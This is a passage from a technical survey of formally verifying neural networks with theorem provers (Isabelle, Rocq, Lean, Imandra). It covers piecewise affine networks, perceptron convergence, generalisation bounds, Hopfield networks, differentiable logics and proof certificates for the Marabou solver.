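Isabelle can compute exactly with the image classifier because its weights are fractions and the step function only compares numbers. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-v})$, is harder because $e^{-v}$ is generally not a fraction. Brucker and Stell define about twenty activation functions and give many of those with exponentials a second version. The second version replaces $e^x$ with the first terms of its Taylor series. With the terms up to $x^2$, this gives

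$$e^x \approx 1 + x + \frac{x^2}{2}$$

This approximation is good only near zero. For $v = 1$, the sigmoid is 0.731 and the replacement gives 0.667. For $v = 5$, the sigmoid is 0.993 and the replacement gives 0.105.

In a classifier with softmax, replacing the exponential with the polynomial can reverse the result. A class with a score of −5 should rank below one with a score of 0, but the polynomial is 8.5 at −5 and 1 at 0, so the classifier picks the wrong class. Adding terms moves the problem further from zero. A proof about the modified network must therefore also show that its scores stay in the range where the approximation works. Alternatively, the entry has a proof method that bounds the true exponential and retries at higher precision when the first attempt is too coarse.

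### A network as a list of linear pieces

A person had to know which closed form to state for the image classifier. In Rocq, a procedure can construct such a form for any ReLU network. *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq* (Aleksandrov and Völlinger, 2023) proves this procedure correct.

Their construction starts with polyhedra. A polyhedron is the set of all points $x$ that satisfy a finite list of inequalities $c \cdot x \le d$, where $c$ is a vector and $d$ a number. An affine function has the form $Mx + b$, with a matrix $M$ and a vector $b$. A piecewise affine function is a finite list of polyhedra, each with its own affine function:

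$$f(x) = M_i x + b_i \quad \text{if } x \in P_i$$

Evaluating $f$ at a point means finding the first polyhedron in the list that contains the point, then applying that polyhedron's matrix and vector.

The inequalities use only ≤, so neighbouring polyhedra share their boundary. Each definition of a piecewise affine function must therefore include a proof that any two pieces agree wherever they overlap. Aleksandrov and Völlinger call this property univalence. ReLU has two pieces, $0$ for $x \le 0$ and $x$ for $-x \le 0$. They overlap only at $x = 0$, where both give 0.

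Aleksandrov and Völlinger chose ≤ because linear programming, the standard method for optimising under linear inequalities, usually uses it. The choice excludes functions that jump. At its threshold, the binary step function would need the value 0 from one piece and 1 from the other, so the image classifier from the Isabelle entry doesn't fit this model. Sigmoid doesn't fit either, because it is curved.

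### Composing the pieces of the example network

If $g$ and $f$ are piecewise affine, then so is the function that applies $g$ and then $f$. Take a piece of $g$ on which $g(x) = Mx + b$, and a piece of $f$ with the constraint $c \cdot z \le d$. Substituting $Mx + b$ for $z$ turns the constraint into

$$(c^{T}M)\,x \;\le\; d - c \cdot b$$

which is again a linear inequality, now about the original input. The new piece has the constraints from $g$ together with the rewritten constraints from $f$. Its formula is also affine, because an affine function of an affine function is affine. Repeating this for every pair of pieces gives the complete list.

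In the example network, $h = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ has two pieces and so does $y = \max(0, 1 - h)$, which makes four pairs:

| Hidden ReLU | Output ReLU | Constraints on the inputs | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | active | x₁ ≤ x₂ | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | x₁ ≤ x₂ and 1 ≤ 0 | none, since no input qualifies |
| active | active | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 | 1 − x₁ + x₂ |
| active | inactive | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 | 0 |

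On the unit square, the last piece contains only the corner (1, 0), where the third piece also gives 0. So $y = 1$ there when $x_1 \le x_2$ and $y = 1 - x_1 + x_2$ otherwise, and the two formulas agree on the diagonal.

Once the pieces are listed, proving properties of the network reduces to linear arithmetic. The first section's claim that $y + x_1 \ge 1$, which simple bounds couldn't establish, can be proved by checking one linear inequality on each piece. Rocq's `lra` command proves such inequalities automatically. As of 2023, Aleksandrov and Völlinger had yet to write the encoding that would pass a network's pieces to `lra`.

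Aleksandrov and Völlinger proved in Rocq that their translation of neural networks into piecewise affine functions is correct. The translation composes a network's layers and returns a piecewise affine function, or fails if a layer isn't piecewise affine. The theorem states that this function and the network give the same output for every input covered by some piece of the function. They point out that the theorem would hold trivially if no piece covered any input, so a separate proof has to show that the pieces cover every input.

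For networks made of linear and ReLU layers, this gap looks easy to close. Their composition theorem already states that the composed function is defined at $x$ if $g$ is defined at $x$ and $f$ is defined at $g(x)$. Linear layers and ReLU are defined everywhere, so induction over the layers should be enough.

### Up to 2ⁿ pieces

The table above has four rows for two ReLUs, and each further ReLU doubles the number of rows. To build a layer, Aleksandrov and Völlinger use concatenation, which places two functions side by side and pairs every piece of one with every piece of the other. A layer of $n$ ReLUs therefore has $2^n$ pieces, one for each pattern of active and inactive nodes. Their example network, with two inputs and two ReLUs, has four pieces, while a layer of 30 ReLUs would have over a billion.

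Usually, no input produces most of these patterns. Each ReLU in the first layer divides the input space along a line, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and $n$ such cuts through a space with $d$ dimensions create at most

$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$$

regions. A layer of 100 ReLUs on two inputs has at most 5,051 regions, compared with about $10^{30}$ patterns. The Rocq construction keeps the empty pieces anyway, as in the second row of the table. The closed form of the Isabelle classifier also shows how much smaller the real number can be. Its 16 hidden nodes have 65,536 patterns of zeros and ones, but eight thresholds on a single number $s$ leave only nine cases.

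Neural network solvers use branch and bound to avoid going through every pattern. Aleksandrov and Völlinger mention another method, a local search over the polyhedra, as future work.

They also suggest Rocq as a fallback for problems that automatic tools fail to solve. Listing the pieces would not help much with these, because problems with too many cases for a solver also have too many for `lra`. A person can do better by using the network's structure. For example, the bound $y \le 1$ follows from the last layer alone, however many nodes come before it. This argument is hard to see in the list of pieces, where everything has been multiplied out.

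### What each prover computes

The two developments also use different kinds of numbers. In Isabelle, the weights are fractions, and the prover can compute a network's exact output for a given input. This is slower than floating point because the fractions get longer with each layer. The compass network's weights have up to nine decimals, so the products in its second layer can have 18, and ten such layers could produce 90. Floating-point hardware avoids this growth by rounding after every operation.

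Aleksandrov and Völlinger use the real numbers of Rocq's standard library with Coquelicot, a real analysis library, so that they can also reason about derivatives. Rocq can't simply run a program on these numbers. Even deciding whether $x \le 0$, which evaluating a ReLU requires, relies on an axiom instead of a calculation. Showing that the example network returns 0.5 for the input (0.8, 0.3) therefore requires a proof, although the `lra` tactic can do the arithmetic.

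| | Brucker and Stell | Aleksandrov and Völlinger |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in a trained network | fractions | real numbers |
| Output for a given input | computed or proved | proved |
| Mismatched layer sizes | ruled out by a proof at import | rejected by Rocq's type checker |
| Activation functions | about twenty, including step and softmax | continuous and piecewise affine |
| Theorem about many networks | the list and matrix models agree | the list of pieces agrees with the network |
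| Theorems about one network | exactly one class, noise tolerance, agreement on test data | none in the paper |

In 2023, Aleksandrov and Völlinger were working with a converter for importing networks into the Rocq model from ONNX, a file format that most machine learning frameworks support. A student had written most of the converter in Rocq and verified its core, so less of the import would have to be trusted without proof than in Isabelle.

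### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Brucker and Stell refer readers to Stell's 2025 doctoral thesis for their approach to verification and further examples. The Isabelle entry's document of April 2026 includes the compass example that had caused trouble in November. Isabelle generates the document from proofs it has checked, so the entry evidently works again.

*Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) contains an Isabelle proof that networks with sigmoid-like activation functions can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval as closely as desired. The usual argument is that a very steep sigmoid is almost a step, and enough small steps can follow any continuous curve. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but it can't be used to check a trained network.

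Aleksandrov and Völlinger also wanted a library for tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. Proofs about whole systems need such a library too. George and colleagues have since built one in Lean as part of a model that includes convolutional and attention layers.

For larger networks, the most useful part of the Isabelle entry may be its theory of Lipschitz continuity, which takes up more than 50 pages of the 2026 document. A function is Lipschitz continuous if, for some constant $K$, changing the input by δ changes the output by at most $K\delta$. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a constant for the whole network. In the example network, changing both inputs by at most δ changes $x_1 - x_2$ by at most 2δ, and neither ReLU can enlarge a change, so $y$ changes by at most 2δ. This takes one step per layer instead of one case per activation pattern, but the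 bound is looser because it allows for every layer amplifying the change as much as it can. The image classifier has no such constant, since its outputs jump at every threshold.

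## Proofs about learning, stored memories and training objectives

A neural network solver needs the weights of a specific network, and the noise theorems of Brucker and Stell also assume fixed weights. In a theorem prover, people can leave the weights unspecified and prove statements about every training set or every order of updates. They can then study whether training ends, how well the trained network will perform on new data, and whether the training objective matches the requirement.

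### A training rule that stops

Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron in 1957. It is a single node that outputs 1 or −1, depending on the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. The training rule goes through the labelled examples repeatedly. When the node misclassifies an example, the rule adds the example to the weights if its label is 1 and subtracts it if its label is −1.

Murphy, Gray and Stewart (2017), in *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem*, proved in Rocq that this process ends with every example classified correctly, provided that some weights $w^*$ classify them all correctly. Data of this kind are linearly separable. The proof counts mistakes. Each correction moves the weights by at least a fixed amount in the direction of $w^*$, so after $k$ mistakes their squared length is at least $Ak^2$ for some constant $A$. But corrections happen only when the current weights point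 the wrong way for an example, so each one adds at most a constant $C$ to the squared length. Hence $Ak^2 \le Ck$, and there can be no more than $C/A$ mistakes. If the weights start at zero, this limit is

$$k \;\le\; \frac{M\,\lVert w^*\rVert^2}{a^2}$$

where $M$ is the largest squared length of an example and $a$ is the smallest margin by which $w^*$ gets an example right.

For logical AND, the node should output 1 only if both inputs are 1. With a constant 1 added to each example for the bias, the weights (−3, 2, 2) separate the four cases with $a = 1$, and $M = 3$, so the limit is 3 × 17 = 51 mistakes. The rule goes through the cases repeatedly in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, makes 18 mistakes and stops at $-4 + 3x_1 + 2x_2$.

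The perceptron learning rule never stops on XOR, which Bowman and Su used for GeneRec, because no single node can separate the cases. The rule's convergence theorem also doesn't extend to networks with several layers. Murphy and colleagues also built a hybrid in which a fast C++ program finds the weights and a Rocq program checks them against the examples, so bugs in the C++ program can't cause a wrong verdict.

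### How far accuracy on samples can mislead

A perceptron that classifies all its training examples correctly may still do badly on new ones. *Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) presents MLCert, a Rocq system for proving limits on the gap between a model's accuracy on training examples and its accuracy on new ones.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model fixed before the samples are drawn. If the $m$ samples are independent, the probability that the model's accuracy on them exceeds its true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$.

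A trained model is different because training chose it for doing well on these very samples. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, the best of them will almost certainly get at least nine right, although nobody can predict coins. One therefore has to allow for every model that training could have chosen. Let $H$ be the set of these models, and suppose it is finite. The probability that at least one of them misleads by more than ε is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, $|H|\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

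$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights of two bits each and 60,000 training samples. Each weight has four possible values, so $|H| = 4^{1000}$ and $\ln|H| \approx 1386$. With δ = 0.05, $\ln(1/\delta) \approx 3$, and the gap between accuracy on the samples and accuracy on new cases is at most $\sqrt{1389/120{,}000} \approx 0.11$. If the network gets 95% of the samples right, it gets at least 84% of new cases right. This bound fails for at most 5% of random draws of the training samples.

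Increasing the confidence by reducing δ to one in a billion raises the limit by less than 0.001. Weight precision has a much larger effect, and with 16 bits per weight the limit grows to 0.30.

In Rocq, Bagnall and Stewart state the theorem about a short probabilistic program. The program draws the samples, runs the training procedure and keeps only the runs in which the accuracy on the samples exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε. They prove that these runs have total probability at most $|H|\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$. The training procedure can be any function from samples to weights, so users can train in TensorFlow without verifying it.

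### Two classifiers for handwritten digits

Bagnall and Stewart trained two networks on EMNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Both have 784 inputs, ten hidden ReLU nodes and ten outputs. There were 240,000 images for training and 40,000 for testing. All the guarantees below hold with δ = $10^{-9}$:

| Weights | Size of the model in bits | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in testing | Guaranteed from training images | Guaranteed from test images |
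|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 15,944 | 92.5% | 92.6% | 77% | 91% |
| 16-bit | 127,104 | 95.8% | 95.7% | 53% | 94% |

Training did not use the test images, so the network counts as fixed in advance and Hoeffding's inequality applies without the term for $|H|$. The gap is then at most 0.016 for both networks.

Training images give a much weaker guarantee than the same number of test images. For the 2-bit network, about 450 test images would have been enough to bound the gap at 0.152, the smallest bound that the formula can give from 240,000 training images. Bagnall and Stewart argue that a bound from training data helps when data are scarce and the model is very small, and that people often spoil a test set by consulting it repeatedly while they choose a model. These are real advantages, but for a larger network it would be better to set aside a few thousand images and use them only once,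 to test the chosen model.

For VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, the formula gives no guarantee with fewer than about 96 million samples, even with two-bit weights. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) still describes such bounds for deep networks as typically vacuous, impossible to compute or limited to particular kinds of model. One alternative to counting models is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels and also works for infinite classes. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues (2026) proved the corresponding bound in Lean.

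All these theorems assume, and Rocq can't check, that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use. Successive frames from one car's camera are nearly identical, so 60,000 of them contain far less information than 60,000 independent images. Bagnall and Stewart also exclude conditions that change after deployment and attackers who tamper with the training data.

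Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average. If the ten digits are equally common, a network that is right 94% of the time could make all its mistakes on sevens and get more than half of them wrong. Bagnall and Stewart suggest using bounds of this kind in proofs about larger systems, for instance to show that a brake controller will very probably apply enough force. But a controller that runs 100 times a second and errs on 1% of its readings errs about once a second. The York team's bound on the Segway network is more useful to a control engineer because it is meant to hold for every input.

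The trusted base is also fairly large. Bagnall and Stewart assumed two textbook inequalities about probability distributions as axioms, together with the basic operations on vectors and floating-point numbers. They measured the accuracies in the table with unverified code.

### Networks that settle into a memory

A feedforward network produces its output after one pass, but a network with feedback might never settle. Hopfield networks, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982, use feedback as memory by storing patterns as stable states, so a network that starts from a damaged pattern should settle into the original. *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk, 2025) formalises these networks in Lean. Its general definition of a network is a directed graph that may contain cycles, whereas Brucker and Stell's numbering of neurons rules cycles out.

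In a Hopfield network, every neuron connects to every other neuron but not to itself, and the weights are symmetric ($w_{uv} = w_{vu}$). Each neuron's activation $a_u$ is 1 or −1. Neurons update one at a time. Updating neuron $u$ sets $a_u$ to 1 if $\sum_{v \ne u} w_{uv}a_v$ is at least the neuron's threshold $\theta_u$, and to −1 otherwise.

The proof that the network settles uses a number called the energy:

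$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{u \ne v} w_{uv}\,a_u a_v + \sum_u \theta_u a_u$$

When only neuron $u$ changes, every term without $a_u$ cancels, and because of the symmetry the rest simplifies to

$$\Delta E = (a_u^{\text{old}} - a_u^{\text{new}})\Big(\sum_{v \ne u} w_{uv}a_v - \theta_u\Big)$$

If the neuron switches from 1 to −1, the first bracket is 2 and the second is negative, so the energy falls. If it switches from −1 to 1, the first bracket is −2 and the second is zero or positive, so the energy falls or stays the same. When the energy stays the same, the number of neurons at 1 increases, so the network can never return to a state it has left. There are only $2^n$ states for $n$ neurons. If the neurons are updated in a fixed cycle, each round changes the state unless it is already stable. The network therefore settles after at most $n \cdot 2^n$ updates.

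Cipollina and colleagues noticed a gap in the textbook theorem while formalising it. If an update schedule never reaches some neuron that needs to change, the network stops changing without being stable. They added a fairness condition, which requires every neuron to be updated again at some later point. The fixed cycle satisfies this condition.

The other conditions matter too. Two neurons with a weight of 1 between them and thresholds of zero settle if they update in turn, but if they start at (1, −1) and update simultaneously, they swap values forever. The two mutually exciting neurons of Bahrami and colleagues also alternate because they update simultaneously. Requiring symmetric weights excludes negative loops, in which one neuron excites another that inhibits it in return.

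### Which patterns a Hopfield network stores

Hebbian learning computes the weights directly from the patterns to be stored. Cipollina and colleagues define it for patterns $p_1, \dots, p_m$ of length $n$, with $m < n$ and all thresholds zero, as

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i p_i^{T} - mI$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Two neurons get a positive weight if they agree in most of the patterns and a negative one if they mostly differ. A pattern $p_j$ is stable if every entry of $Wp_j$ has the same sign as the matching entry of $p_j$. Cipollina and colleagues prove that

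$$W p_j = (n - m)\,p_j + \sum_{i \ne j} p_i\,(p_i \cdot p_j)$$

If the patterns are orthogonal, meaning that $p_i \cdot p_j = 0$ for every pair, the sum is zero and each pattern is stable. Otherwise the sum can flip some of the signs, unless the absolute values of the products $p_i \cdot p_j$ add up to less than $n - m$.

This limit is easy to exceed. For the patterns (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), the inner product is 1, which equals $n - m$. For the second pattern, $Wp = (2, 2, 0)$. The third neuron's sum is exactly at its threshold, so the neuron switches to 1 and the network loses the pattern.

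Even with orthogonal patterns, the network may recall the wrong one. Let $p = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $q = (1, -1, 1, -1)$ be the stored patterns. The Hebbian weights are −2 between neurons 1 and 4, −2 between neurons 2 and 3, and zero elsewhere. The stable states are $p$, $q$, $-p$ and $-q$, although only $p$ and $q$ were stored. Flipping the first entry of $p$ gives $(-1, 1, -1, -1)$. If neuron 1 updates first, the network restores $p$. If neuron 4 updates first, it switches to 1 and the network settles into $-q$. The convergence theorem covers both outcomes, so using a Hopfield network reliably as a memory also requires a theorem about how much damage it can repair, and with which update order.

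### Boltzmann machines

A Boltzmann machine uses the same energy but updates its neurons at random. In the version that Cipollina and colleagues formalise, activations are 0 or 1, and a neuron becomes active with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta E_u / T}}$$

Here $\Delta E_u$ is the energy with the neuron active minus the energy with it inactive, and the temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. As $T$ approaches zero, the update becomes deterministic, as in a Hopfield network.

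The probabilities of such a machine's states can settle even though the machine never stays in one state. Cipollina and colleagues prove that if each step picks a neuron at random, exactly one distribution stays the same from step to step. In it, a state with energy $E$ has probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. For two neurons with a weight of 1 and thresholds of zero, the state with both active has energy −1 and the other three have energy 0. Both neurons are then active about 48% of the time at $T = 1$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $T = 0.1$.

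The proof first shows that between any two states the flow of probability is equal in both directions, so this distribution doesn't change. To rule out other unchanging distributions, Cipollina and colleagues show that the machine can get from any state to any other and may also stay where it is. They then apply the Perron–Frobenius theorem about matrices without negative entries, which no one had proved in Lean 4 before. Proving that theorem took 5,400 of the project's 16,000 lines. The result guarantees that the machine approaches the distribution from any starting state, but not how quickly, and large networks can approach it very slowly.

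Cipollina and colleagues also verify one step of a learning rule. To make a pattern more probable, the rule compares how often two neurons are active together in the pattern and in the freely running machine, and changes the weight between them in proportion to the difference. They prove that this change is the exact gradient of the pattern's log-probability, up to a constant factor, and that the loss is convex.

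Cipollina and colleagues prove this only for a single pattern. Fitting one pattern is a poor objective because the machine can always do better by making every other pattern less likely. The extension to many patterns should be short, because their gradient is the average of the individual gradients and an average of convex functions is convex. Hidden neurons, which belong to no pattern, are harder to handle because they generally destroy convexity, and Cipollina and colleagues leave them to future work.

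### Turning a specification into a loss

Most networks learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures their error on the training data. A requirement such as "the output is at least 0.6 and at most 1" is either true or false, so it gives training no slope to follow. Differentiable logics replace true and false with numbers. In the logic DL2, true is 0, and the more an inequality fails, the more negative its value. Joining two conditions with "and" adds their values. For the input (0.8, 0.3), the example network outputs 0.5, which misses the lower limit by 0.1 and meets the upper one, so the requirement has the value −0.1. Training can then adjust the weights to bring this value closer to zero.

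Other differentiable logics are defined differently, and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) compares seven of them in Rocq. It extends *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024). Four of the seven are fuzzy logics, with values from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Two are versions of Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which describes signals that change over time.

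Shadow-lifting is the property that matters most for training. A logic has it if, when all parts of a conjunction have the same value, improving any one of them improves the whole. Suppose two requirements both have the value 0.7, and training raises one to 0.8. In product logic, the conjunction rises from 0.49 to 0.56. In Gödel logic, which takes the minimum, it stays at 0.7, so the training objective does not reflect the improvement.

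| Logic | "a and b" | Shadow-lifting | Repeating a requirement changes nothing | Grouping doesn't matter | Sound proof rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Yager | a curved variant of Łukasiewicz | no | no | yes | unknown |
| Product | a × b | yes | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | a + b | yes | no | yes | yes |
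| STLν | a smooth blend that favours the lowest value | yes | yes | no | unlikely |
| STL∞ | min(a, b) | no | yes | yes | yes, for a restricted version |

No logic can have "yes" in every column. Affeldt and colleagues cite a proof by Varnai and Dimarogonas that a logic with shadow-lifting can't also have both of the next two properties. A smooth, symmetric logic shows the conflict. If repetition changes nothing, "and" must behave like an average when its two values are close, so 0.52 and 0.50 give about 0.51. Combining this with another 0.52 gives about 0.515. But if grouping doesn't matter, we can combine the two 0.52s first, which gives 0.52, and combining that with 0.50 gives about 0.51.

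The last column is about rules for deriving one formula from others. Soundness means that the formulas' values are consistent with every derivation. For example, "a and b" implies "a", so the value of "a and b" should never exceed that of "a". This holds if "a and b" takes the minimum of the two values, but not if it takes STLν's blend, which exceeds the minimum when both values are positive and different. Affeldt and colleagues proved soundness for new sets of rules for DL2 and STL∞, and for existing rules for Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic.

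Even when a logic's rules are sound, a requirement can get a perfect score without being satisfied. In Łukasiewicz logic, "a or b" is min(a + b, 1), so joining two half-true statements with "or" gives a completely true one. The fuzzy logics also need a way to score comparisons, and the one that Affeldt and colleagues use gives "1 = 2" the value 2/3. DL2 avoids both problems because it gives a conjunction the perfect score of zero only if every part holds.

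Shadow-lifting was easy to prove for product logic, where the derivative is a power of the common value, and for DL2, where it is 1. The Rocq definition tests only positive values, which DL2 never uses, but this doesn't matter because DL2's derivative is 1 everywhere. The proof for STLν was much harder. Varnai and Dimarogonas had sketched it for positive values only, so Affeldt and colleagues supplied the negative case. They also had to prove L'Hôpital's rule first, a standard result about limits of quotients. They found errors in their own earlier scaling of comparisons too. They haven't yet formalised two other properties Varnai and Dimarogonas wanted, a weak form of smoothness and insensitivity to the scale of the values.

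Shadow-lifting gives training a direction for improvement but doesn't guarantee that the trained network will meet the requirement. Training also evaluates the loss at a finite number of inputs, so even a loss of zero leaves the inputs in between unchecked, and a solver still has to check the trained network. Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks, therefore translates the same requirement into both a training loss and a solver query.

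## Executable networks and checked solver proofs in Imandra

A solver can answer such a query wrongly, so anyone who relies on the answer needs a way to check it or to avoid using the solver. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University and elsewhere have tried both approaches with Imandra, an interactive theorem prover from a company of the same name. Its designers originally intended it for financial software.

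Definitions in Imandra are programs in a subset of OCaml, a functional programming language. The example network and its bound look like this:

```
let relu x = if x >. 0. then x else 0.
let net x1 x2 = relu (1. -. relu (x1 -. x2))
theorem bounded x1 x2 = net x1 x2 <=. 1. [@@auto]
```

The dots mark operations on real numbers. Calling `net 0.8 0.3` runs the program and returns 0.5, whereas the Rocq model of Aleksandrov and Völlinger needs a proof to establish that output. The theorem is about the program itself, so nobody has to maintain a separate matching model. The annotation `[@@auto]` tells Imandra to search for a proof automatically. To test a claim that the output is always at least 0.2, Imandra can look for a counterexample, such as $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the user can run the program on it.

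### Proofs for networks of any size

*CheckINN* (Desmartin, Passmore and colleagues, 2022) presents a library of network definitions for Imandra. One of its theorems is that, in a fully connected network with any number of layers and nodes, raising the inputs never lowers an output if all weights, biases and inputs are positive.

Unfolding the definitions can't prove this theorem, because the number of layers is unknown. Imandra's automatic method, the waterfall, first simplifies the goal and looks for counterexamples. If these steps don't settle the goal, the waterfall generalises it and chooses an induction. For this theorem, it found six possible inductions, narrowed them to two and chose one that works through the network layer by layer. The proof then stalled, and Imandra displayed the goals it could not simplify. From these, Desmartin and colleagues derived two lemmas: positive inputs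 to a layer give positive outputs, and a single layer is monotone. With these lemmas, Imandra completed the proof by itself.

The theorem's condition on biases is unnecessary, because with ReLU and non-negative weights, a node's output can't fall when its inputs rise, whatever the bias. As stated, the theorem doesn't apply to the Segway network, which has positive weights but a negative output bias. A version without the condition would. On each of the York team's boxes, the network's lowest output would then be at the lowest corner and its highest output at the highest corner, so two evaluations per box could replace Marabou's search.

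The library also covers convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect local patterns. Desmartin and colleagues wanted to prove that if an image contains a smile, as a person would define one, the network classifies it as a happy face. Part of the argument concerns the last layer. If the earlier layers produce a list of numbers with a few very high values, and the "happy" weight exceeds the "sad" weight at each of those positions, it seems to follow that "happy" gets the higher score.

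This is false in general. For the values (1, 0.1, 0.1), the happy weights (0.6, 0, 0) give 0.6, while the sad weights (0.5, 5, 5) give 1.5. It holds if every value is 0 or 1, because the low values then contribute nothing. Imandra found a proof of this by induction for lists of any length. It also holds if the weights are all 0 or 1 and there are enough high values, but Imandra could not complete that proof automatically. Desmartin and colleagues instead fixed the length of the list, so that Imandra could unfold every recursive function and leave only arithmetic. This worked for up to eight values within 300 seconds.

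They consider the rest of the theorem about smiles trivial once these conditions hold, but it would still require a proof that the filters turn every smile into the expected pattern. That looks like the harder part for a trained network.

### Robustness of a small image classifier

To check claims about a single network, Desmartin and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 144 images of happy and sad faces, each 9 × 9 pixels, and converted its weights to integers. They then used Imandra's `blast` procedure, which doesn't support real numbers. `blast` passes the problem to a SAT solver, a program for formulas whose variables are true or false.

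They checked four definitions of robustness on one happy face and one sad face. Each check needed one line of code and ran for 89 to 117 seconds. For both faces, `blast` refuted the claim that a change of size 1 never alters the class, but it proved that such a change has only a limited effect on the scores. The same network can therefore satisfy one definition of robustness and violate another.

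However, the proofs may cover very little. In the published sample definition, the size of a change is the number of pixels that differ. If the pixels must also be black or white, as Desmartin and colleagues suggest to reduce the search, only 82 images lie within distance 1 of the original. Running the network on all 82 would be much faster than a proof. One of the properties that `blast` proved would hold for every network with two outputs, if its definition uses the same measure. The property is that the output changes by at most twice as much as the input. Any changed input differs in at least one pixel, and at most two outputs can change.

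### Lists, functions and records

The ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with 300 ReLUs each, were too large for `blast` even with integer weights. In *Neural Networks in Imandra*, Desmartin, Passmore and Komendantskaya (2022) investigated whether a different representation of the weight matrices would help.

CheckINN first represented matrices as lists of lists. For the hidden node of the example network, with the bias first, the matrix is `[[0; 1; -1]]`. Lists work well for induction because a proof can remove one element at a time, but they are poorly suited to calculation. To find the entry in row 30 and column 40, the prover has to step through the rows and then the entries, unfolding a recursive call at each step.

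The second representation is a function that returns an entry directly:

```
let hidden = function
  | Rows -> 1
  | Cols -> 3
  | Value (0,1) -> 1
  | Value (0,2) -> -1
  | _ -> 0
```

Most matrix operations then need no recursion, although summing the products still does. Imandra expands these sums only where the proof needs them and stores intermediate results so that different parts of the proof can share them.

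Using real numbers as weights unexpectedly made termination harder to prove. A function that returns both a matrix's entries and its number of rows must give them the same type, so if the entries are real numbers, the number of rows must be a real number too. Imandra accepts a recursive function only if it can prove that the function terminates. Counting down from a whole number must end, but a sequence of positive real numbers can decrease forever, as 1, ½, ¼ and so on do. Desmartin and colleagues therefore defined a function that rounds real numbers down and proved several lemmas about it. The automatic proofs then worked for real weights without further help.

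A record with separate fields for the dimensions and the entries avoids the type problem, but its matrix operations are recursive again.

| Matrices as | What succeeded | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | induction over networks of any size; `blast` on small integer networks | ACAS Xu, even after pruning |
| Functions | many pruned ACAS Xu problems, with integer or real weights | the full ACAS Xu networks |
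| Records | whole-number dimensions together with real entries | every pruned ACAS Xu test that the functions had completed |

Pruning here means setting the 90% of weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. In the published results, Imandra settled 108 of 167 problems on the pruned networks and reached the five-hour limit on the other 59.

Desmartin and colleagues describe this as verifying the properties on some of the pruned networks. But 105 of the 108 answers are "SAT", which in this field normally means that a counterexample exists. Their table also uses this label for the results of Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, on the full networks. If the label means the same for both tools, Imandra proved a property only three times. Pruning must also have broken the first property in at least 16 cases, because Reluplex had proved it for 41 of the 45 full networks and Imandra returned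 "SAT" for 20 pruned ones. The experiment shows that the choice of data structure can decide whether a proof search finishes. It gives almost no evidence about the safety of the original networks, for which Desmartin and colleagues recommended connecting Imandra to a specialised solver such as Marabou.

### Why a solver's "no" needs a certificate

When Marabou finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. When Marabou reports that none exists, users can't check the result this way and have to trust every step of its search through many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

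Marabou is a large program with many optimisations, and it calculates in floating point. Whether linear inequalities contradict each other often depends on the sign of a number, which rounding can get wrong. In double precision, for example, 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 gives about −0.00000000000000003 instead of 0. A program that treated this result as negative would report a contradiction where none exists.

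Proving such a program correct would be nearly infeasible, so Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended Marabou to produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. The certificate is a tree whose root is the original query. Each branching splits a query into two cases, usually by whether a particular ReLU is active. Each leaf is a case that linear equations and inequalities alone rule out, and it stores a list of numbers that proves this. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the solver builds the tree during the search, adding nodes whenever it splits a case.

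### Farkas' lemma

The numbers in the leaves come from a classical theorem about linear inequalities. Let $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and $q_1, \dots, q_M$ be linear expressions in the variables $x$, possibly with constant terms. Farkas' lemma states that the system

$$p_i(x) = 0 \;\text{ for all } i, \qquad q_j(x) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } j$$

has no solution exactly when there are numbers $c_i$ and non-negative numbers $d_j$ for which all variables cancel in

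$$\sum_i c_i\,p_i(x) + \sum_j d_j\,q_j(x)$$

and a negative constant remains.

One direction is easy to prove. If the system had a solution, the first sum would be zero and the second at least zero, so the total could not be negative. A checker needs only this direction, because it only has to confirm that the numbers rule out a solution. The other direction guarantees that suitable numbers exist whenever the system has no solution. Isac and colleagues showed that Marabou can construct them while it runs the simplex algorithm, its method for solving linear systems.

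### A certificate for the example network

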